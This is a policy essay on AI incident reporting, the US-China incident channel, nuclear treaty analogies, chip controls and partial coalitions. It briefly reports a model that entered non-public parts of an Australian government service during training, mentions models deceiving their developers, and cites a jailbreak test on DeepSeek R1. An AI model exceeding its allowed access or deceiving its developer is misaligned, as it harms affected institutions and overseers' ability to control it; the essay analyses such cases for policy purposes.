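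Secrecy is easier to handle if the alert is separate from the investigation. When a model is stolen, other governments need to know on the first day which model it was, what it can do and whether the thieves seem to be using it. They don't need to know how the thieves got in, and sharing that would help other thieves. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the AI Act binds officials to protect trade secrets. No court can enforce confidentiality between countries, so governments would probably share much less with rivals than with allies.

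Someone then has to act on the report. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that a duty to report does not give the recipient the ability to respond, and recommends that institutions appoint staff and agree on procedures while setting up the reporting system. After the theft, the developer would close the breach and replace its passwords and keys. Governments could ask cloud companies to search their machines for the stolen model, and hosting sites could block anyone who tried to publish it. Hospitals and power companies could prepare for attacks. A site could recognise an exact copy by its hash, but the thieves could defeat that check by changing the weights slightly. These steps are most useful in the first few days, and many of them require help from companies in other countries.

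### Too early for statistics

No official totals show whether developers comply. California's emergency office must publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in January 2027, and New York's reporting duty takes effect the same month. The EU's enforcement powers date only from August 2026. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it draws on news stories, so it covers only the incidents that journalists report.

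California's first figures will be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that developers had no incidents, that they hid their incidents, or that the law did not cover the ones they had. The Hugging Face hack shows that the last explanation is a real possibility.

Another recent case crossed a border. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is a U.S. ally, but China could mistake the same accident on one of its government computers for an American cyberattack.

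### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Their first summit, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, produced few major new agreements, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). The incident channel came out of their second meeting.

On 20 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain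 close communication*, 2026).

Late on the night of 25 September, the White House published a list of summit results that included a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Earlier that day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had reported that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement. China confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day. The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", and the next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up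 a new AI safety* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary did not list these subjects. A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange.

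Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

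It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But accounts of the summit mention no separate session for officials and report nothing new about the channel. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the dialogue is for information sharing and the channel is for incident reporting. The governments have not announced anything about incident response, named the officials who would staff the channel, or defined the incidents that would require its use. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knows what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent has referred only to "serious" incidents, which could mean a death,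 a certain amount of damage, or a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

The last question is difficult to answer for the stolen model. If criminals had taken it, both governments would be at risk, and an early warning would help China with little harm to the United States. If American investigators suspected Chinese intelligence, a warning would alert the thieves that they had been found. The agreement may need an exception for suspected espionage, but investigators rarely know in the first few days who is responsible.

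The channel looks more useful for a runaway model like the one in Australia. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that unless the two sides agree on when to give notice and how to respond, one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An American official could call Beijing, explain which Chinese computers the model had entered and say that the developer had shut it down. China could not be sure this was true, since a government that had launched a real attack could make the same call. It could at least check whether the intrusion stopped.

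The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a detonation. That trigger is much clearer than "serious". Each could also expect the other to answer, which is not certain between Washington and Beijing. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

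### Two nuclear models

Civil nuclear power offers two ways to organise warnings among many countries, both of which followed the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident nearly three days later, and only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for safety in another country. The state where the accident happened must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. That state gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then sends further information as it becomes available, including the likely cause, the weather and the protective measures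 it is taking. Each party names a contact point, and the agency keeps one open around the clock. The United States and China are members.

The other model is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which dates from 1990. It rates events from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Experts consider the effect on people and the environment, the loss of control over radiation inside the plant, and the failure of safety systems. An event that harmed nobody can still reach level 3 if enough safety systems failed.

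| | Notification convention | Event scale |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Give other countries time to protect themselves | Explain the severity of an event to the public |
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and affect safety elsewhere | Any event with safety significance |
| Who decides | The state where the accident happened | The state where the event happened |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
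| Main weakness for AI | Much AI harm has no measurable release | Ratings take time and can change |

The convention is the better model for an alert system because severity is often unclear at first. In March 2011 Japan initially rated the accident at Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 only a month after the earthquake. Neighbours who had waited for a high rating would have learned of the danger too late. A scale would help afterwards, when governments wanted to compare incidents or decide which to investigate jointly. It would also give some weight to events such as the theft on 1 March, in which the safeguards failed but nobody had yet been hurt.

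The convention also shows that a reporting rule does not need a numerical threshold. It lets the state that has the accident judge how much radiation matters for another country's safety. An AI version could require notice of any incident that may cause serious harm abroad. Almost every theft of frontier weights would qualify, since thieves can use a copied model anywhere. But AI evaluators do not yet agree on how dangerous a given model is, whereas nuclear experts share methods for estimating the effects of a radioactive release.

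The convention makes reporting accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, a gap that AI negotiators would probably want to copy. If an AI agreement did the same for military models, more states might sign it, but some of the most dangerous incidents would go unreported.

### Why would anyone report?

A developer that reports a theft may lose customers, and a government that reports one may reveal a weakness to its rivals. Sceptics conclude that neither will report the incidents that matter most. The Soviet Union stayed silent after Chernobyl, when there was no convention on reporting nuclear accidents, but a country that has joined one may still withhold information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was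 responsible.

A simple calculation shows what would change a developer's mind. Suppose that admitting a theft would cost it $50 million in lost business. If it hides the theft and somebody finds out, it loses the same $50 million plus an extra amount, E, in fines, lawsuits and lost trust. With a probability of discovery p, it does better to report when:

p × ($50 million + E) > $50 million

If E, the extra penalty for a cover-up, is only California's maximum fine of $1 million, then p, the chance of discovery, must be above 98% for reporting to be cheaper than concealment, so the fine hardly matters. If customers and courts would punish a cover-up by a further $200 million, a 20% chance of discovery is enough. If regulators also kept the report confidential, so that admitting the theft cost only $10 million, a 4% chance would be enough. Better detection, heavier penalties for concealment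 and gentler treatment of companies that report honestly therefore reinforce one another.

American aviation has protected people who report their own mistakes since 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names. The regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. This works well for errors that might otherwise go unnoticed, but it would be a poor rule for an AI developer that had ignored repeated warnings about its security. Protection for developers should therefore depend on prompt reporting and should not excuse recklessness.

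Whether outsiders can detect an incident depends on its type. If a cyberattack hits another organisation, the victim can disclose it. Hugging Face could have revealed the July hack even if OpenAI had said nothing. Outsiders might learn of a theft of model weights only if the thieves published the model or used it in a way that experts could recognise. A model that deceives its developer inside the company may leave no outside trace. Governments can therefore expect fairly honest reports of cyberattacks on other organisations, but should expect many thefts and deceptions to go unreported unless employees speak up.

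California's law protects only some of those employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer investigating the theft would probably qualify, but a colleague on another team who heard about it might not. Because the theft alone is not reportable, the engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that it had broken the law in some other way.

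The protection also covers only disclosures to American authorities and to certain people inside the company, not to a foreign government that may be in danger. A Chinese engineer who warned the United States about a stolen or runaway Chinese model would risk prosecution for revealing state secrets. Insiders can therefore contribute to incident reporting between rival countries only if they first persuade their own government to use the channel.

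## Do partial agreements restrain those outside them?

A partial agreement binds only the states that sign it. If the members of Amodei's coalition tested their models and held back the dangerous ones, a developer elsewhere could still build and release a similar model. The value of the members' rules therefore depends on how soon outsiders would catch up and whether the members could influence them.

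### How long a members-only safeguard would last

Open-weight models give the best evidence on timing. Anyone can download them, run them and remove their safeguards, so no government can recall a dangerous ability once an open-weight model has it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose weights developers keep private, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

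Suppose a coalition developer releases a model on 1 January that could help people attack hospital computers, and the coalition's rules require it to have strong safeguards. With a four-month lag, a model with the same ability but removable safeguards would be available around 1 May. Hospitals and software companies could fix many of their weaknesses by then. If the ability concerned biological weapons, four months would be far too short to develop and stockpile new vaccines.

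The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions developers can't see. The private tests are probably a better guide to dangerous work, because developers can't train on them.

But outsiders can cause harm without reaching the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Safeguards on the newest closed models would not prevent attacks made with an open-weight model.

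### Access to members' markets

Members can influence outsiders by setting conditions for selling in their countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the Brussels effect. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and if maintaining two versions of its product costs more than maintaining one, it follows those rules everywhere.

A developer trains a frontier model once, so when it runs a dangerous-capability test that the EU requires, it also learns about the model it sells in Brazil. But a developer can easily release a model in one place and withhold it in another. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and released them elsewhere.

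Market rules restrain a company even less if it gives its models away. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. Italians could still download the model itself. This may change. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. Those developers would then need paying customers, and coalition members could demand tests in return for access to customers in their countries.

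### Chips as leverage

A coalition can also withhold what outsiders need to build frontier models. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has long supported export controls, but executives at Chinese AI companies have named the chip shortage as a main constraint too.

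For years Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips in other countries. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Malaysian company, for example, could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one.

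Limits on chips could make a coalition's safeguards hold substantially longer. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model every six months, and each one arrives four months behind the frontier. Just before each new release, its latest model is ten months behind. If a chip shortage stretched the wait between releases to a year, that lag would grow to 16 months. But other Chinese developers might release better models during the wait.

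American policy on chips has also been unsteady. In November 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of companies already listed for such controls. This was part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. Two months later, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. A coalition that withholds chips therefore has to expect the other side to withhold goods such as rare earths in return.

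The controls are also poorly designed to change how Chinese developers behave. They depend mainly on who the buyer is and how powerful the chips are. A Chinese developer can't get more chips by testing its models for biological risks, so the controls may slow it down without making it more careful. To use chips as leverage, the United States would have to offer them in return for something, such as joining a testing agreement.

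Developers outside a coalition can also use its members' models to build their own. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close partly by distilling American models on a large scale, and argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If coalition members held back their strongest models, outsiders would have less to copy. But Gan's simulations suggest that a slowdown by one side alone can still raise the risk to the world.

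### The San Francisco Declaration

The existing coalition was built around supply chains, and its members have agreed to little on safety. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, under the Pax Silica initiative. The State Department release quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

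The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports and energy networks. They also proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on the security and resilience of AI. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules, but it has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

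The first ten signatories did not include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, or the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign later, though some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much the United States had spent from a proposed $250 million fund for the initiative.

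Pax Silica could still become the basis for a safety coalition. It grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026). But MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a related declaration in June that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Members who joined to attract investment and secure supplies may be reluctant to add tests and limits.

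China has responded to the declaration with hostility, although the declaration does not name it. A foreign ministry spokesperson said countries should not form exclusive circles in AI, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

### Imitation

Outsiders may also copy a rule because they find it useful, or because they want to appear responsible. AI rules have spread this way on paper. American states have copied one compute threshold, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers the same four risks as the EU's code of practice.

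Safety practices have spread less. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a test by the US centre CAISI in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Both findings come from American organisations, and newer Chinese models may do better, but the findings suggest that a company can adopt another country's list of risks long before it does the expensive work of managing them.

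### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

If a coalition can slow outsiders but not make them careful, its long-term value depends on whether they eventually join. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can force a state to stay in a treaty, so Barrett looked for treaties that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

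A simple version of the model has 20 identical countries. A country that restrains itself pays a cost of 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. No country acts alone, because it would pay 10 to get 3. If k countries act together, each of them gets:

3k − 10

In a treaty of three countries, each member would lose 1, while in a treaty of four, each would gain 2. The treaty of four is stable because if one country left, the other three would stop restraining themselves, and the country that left would lose its gain of 2. A fifth country would gain 12 by staying outside but only 5 by joining, so the treaty stops at four, even though each country would gain 50 if all 20 joined.

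Higher stakes make this worse, because the treaty shrinks as the gains from full cooperation grow. If the benefit rises from 3 to 6, two countries are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, and no third country wants to join, even though full cooperation would now be worth 110 to each country.

Trade can change the result. Suppose that trade with each other country is worth 1, that members trade only with members, and that they keep restraining themselves whoever else joins. When k other countries have joined, the next country gains by joining if:

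3 − 10 + k − (19 − k) > 0

A country that joins gains k in trade with members and loses 19 − k in trade with the remaining outsiders. Joining is attractive only when k is at least 14. Above that number, everyone wants to join and nobody wants to leave. A coalition that uses trade in this way therefore has to start large or include the most valuable trading partners.

### Why the ozone agreements grew

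Barrett later used the ozone agreements as an example of a treaty that changed states' incentives in this way. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to cooperate on ozone research and monitoring but accepted no limits on CFCs, the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Two years later, under the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. They also agreed to ban trade in these chemicals with states outside the protocol, unless those states could show they were meeting the same limits.

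The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so its first members accounted for most of the market. In 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified both agreements, and the parties had replaced the original cuts with an almost complete phase-out.

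The members also had unusually strong reasons to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that limits on CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.3 trillion even if no other country took part. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and expected to sell substitutes.

Starting with a framework does not produce the same result by itself. Governments adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992, and rich countries accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Kyoto had no comparable trade measures. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

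### Why missile controls stayed partial

The Missile Technology Control Regime also dates from 1987. Seven industrial democracies agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kg for 300 km, and of the technology to make them. The regime now has 35 members, but it is still informal and does not limit the missiles that members build for themselves.

The Missile Technology Control Regime had some effect on outsiders. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile, which relied on foreign technology, and joined the regime in 1993. China promised to follow the guidelines in the early 1990s, under pressure from American sanctions, and in 2002 published a control list similar to the regime's. China applied to join in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it. North Korea developed missiles from Soviet designs and sold them to countries such as Iran, so buyers had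 a supplier whom the members could not control.

| | Ozone agreements | Missile controls | Chip controls in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | A few large companies | Several states, some outside the regime | A few companies, mostly in the United States and its partners |
| Do members limit themselves? | Yes | No | No |
| Can outsiders escape the restrictions? | Yes, by joining or complying | Sometimes, but existing members can block them | Not by accepting safety rules |
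| Advantage from breaking the rule | Mainly commercial | Military | Commercial and military |

Production of AI chips is nearly as concentrated as production of CFCs was, which is the best reason to think trade measures could work. In most other respects, the chip controls are closer to the missile regime. They withhold a valuable technology from a rival while the United States and its partners keep using it, so the rival has good reason to build its own supply. Under the ozone model, coalition members would have to accept the same limits themselves and sell chips to any other state that accepted them.

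Whether a partial agreement spreads to other countries also depends on what it requires. A country that tests its own models or learns of incidents early protects its own people even if others do nothing, much as the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs alone. Agreements on testing and incidents therefore have a fair chance of gaining members. Limits on development are harder to spread, because a country that stops alone may lose its lead.

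Barrett's model gives some reason to hope for a limit between the United States and China. Free riding is most damaging when a treaty needs many members, but these two countries hold most of the computing power. If each would resume development when the other did, neither could benefit from the other's restraint without restraining itself. They would still need to notice cheating in time, but they would not need to wait for a coalition to grow to 20 members. A coalition that excludes China could delay such a deal by making the two sides less willing to talk.

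### Could a partial agreement replace a treaty?

A partial agreement can reduce the pressure for a stronger one, as the 1963 test ban did. Governments could point to their shared tests and incident channel as proof that they were dealing with AI. Companies that had adapted to the agreement would have a reason to oppose a stricter one.

Talks can also continue for reasons that have little to do with a treaty. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the former American diplomat Jeannette Chu supports the dialogue because it would help the United States understand China's progress and vulnerabilities, and perhaps exploit them. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to share very little.

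### Do voluntary commitments last?

Many partial agreements would rely on promises that no court can enforce. Anthropic made one of the best-known in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which said the company would pause training if its safeguards fell behind a model's dangerous abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would be less able to do safety research. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements on its own. Its new policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

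Anthropic's reasoning is that of a single country in Barrett's model, which loses 10 by restraining itself and gains back 3. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in continuing, so its explanation does not prove that a pause would have been useless. But a promise that becomes harder to keep as competitors advance is likely to fail when it matters. A promise to pause if others do would be easier to keep, though each developer would need a way to check that the others had paused.

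Supporters of partial agreements can reply that common measurements often outlast commitments. President Trump revoked the executive order that introduced the 10^26 threshold, but state laws still use it. The network of government testers dropped "safety" from its name but later published a joint testing guide. Anthropic has kept measuring its models since it gave up its promise to pause, and in October it gave outside evaluators more access.

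Measurement alone doesn't restrain anyone, and a company that can withdraw a promise can also stop publishing its results. But measurement can make a later rule much easier to enforce. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government, which had already accepted the ban, inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell. The scientists could detect the violation because governments had funded the measurements for decades.
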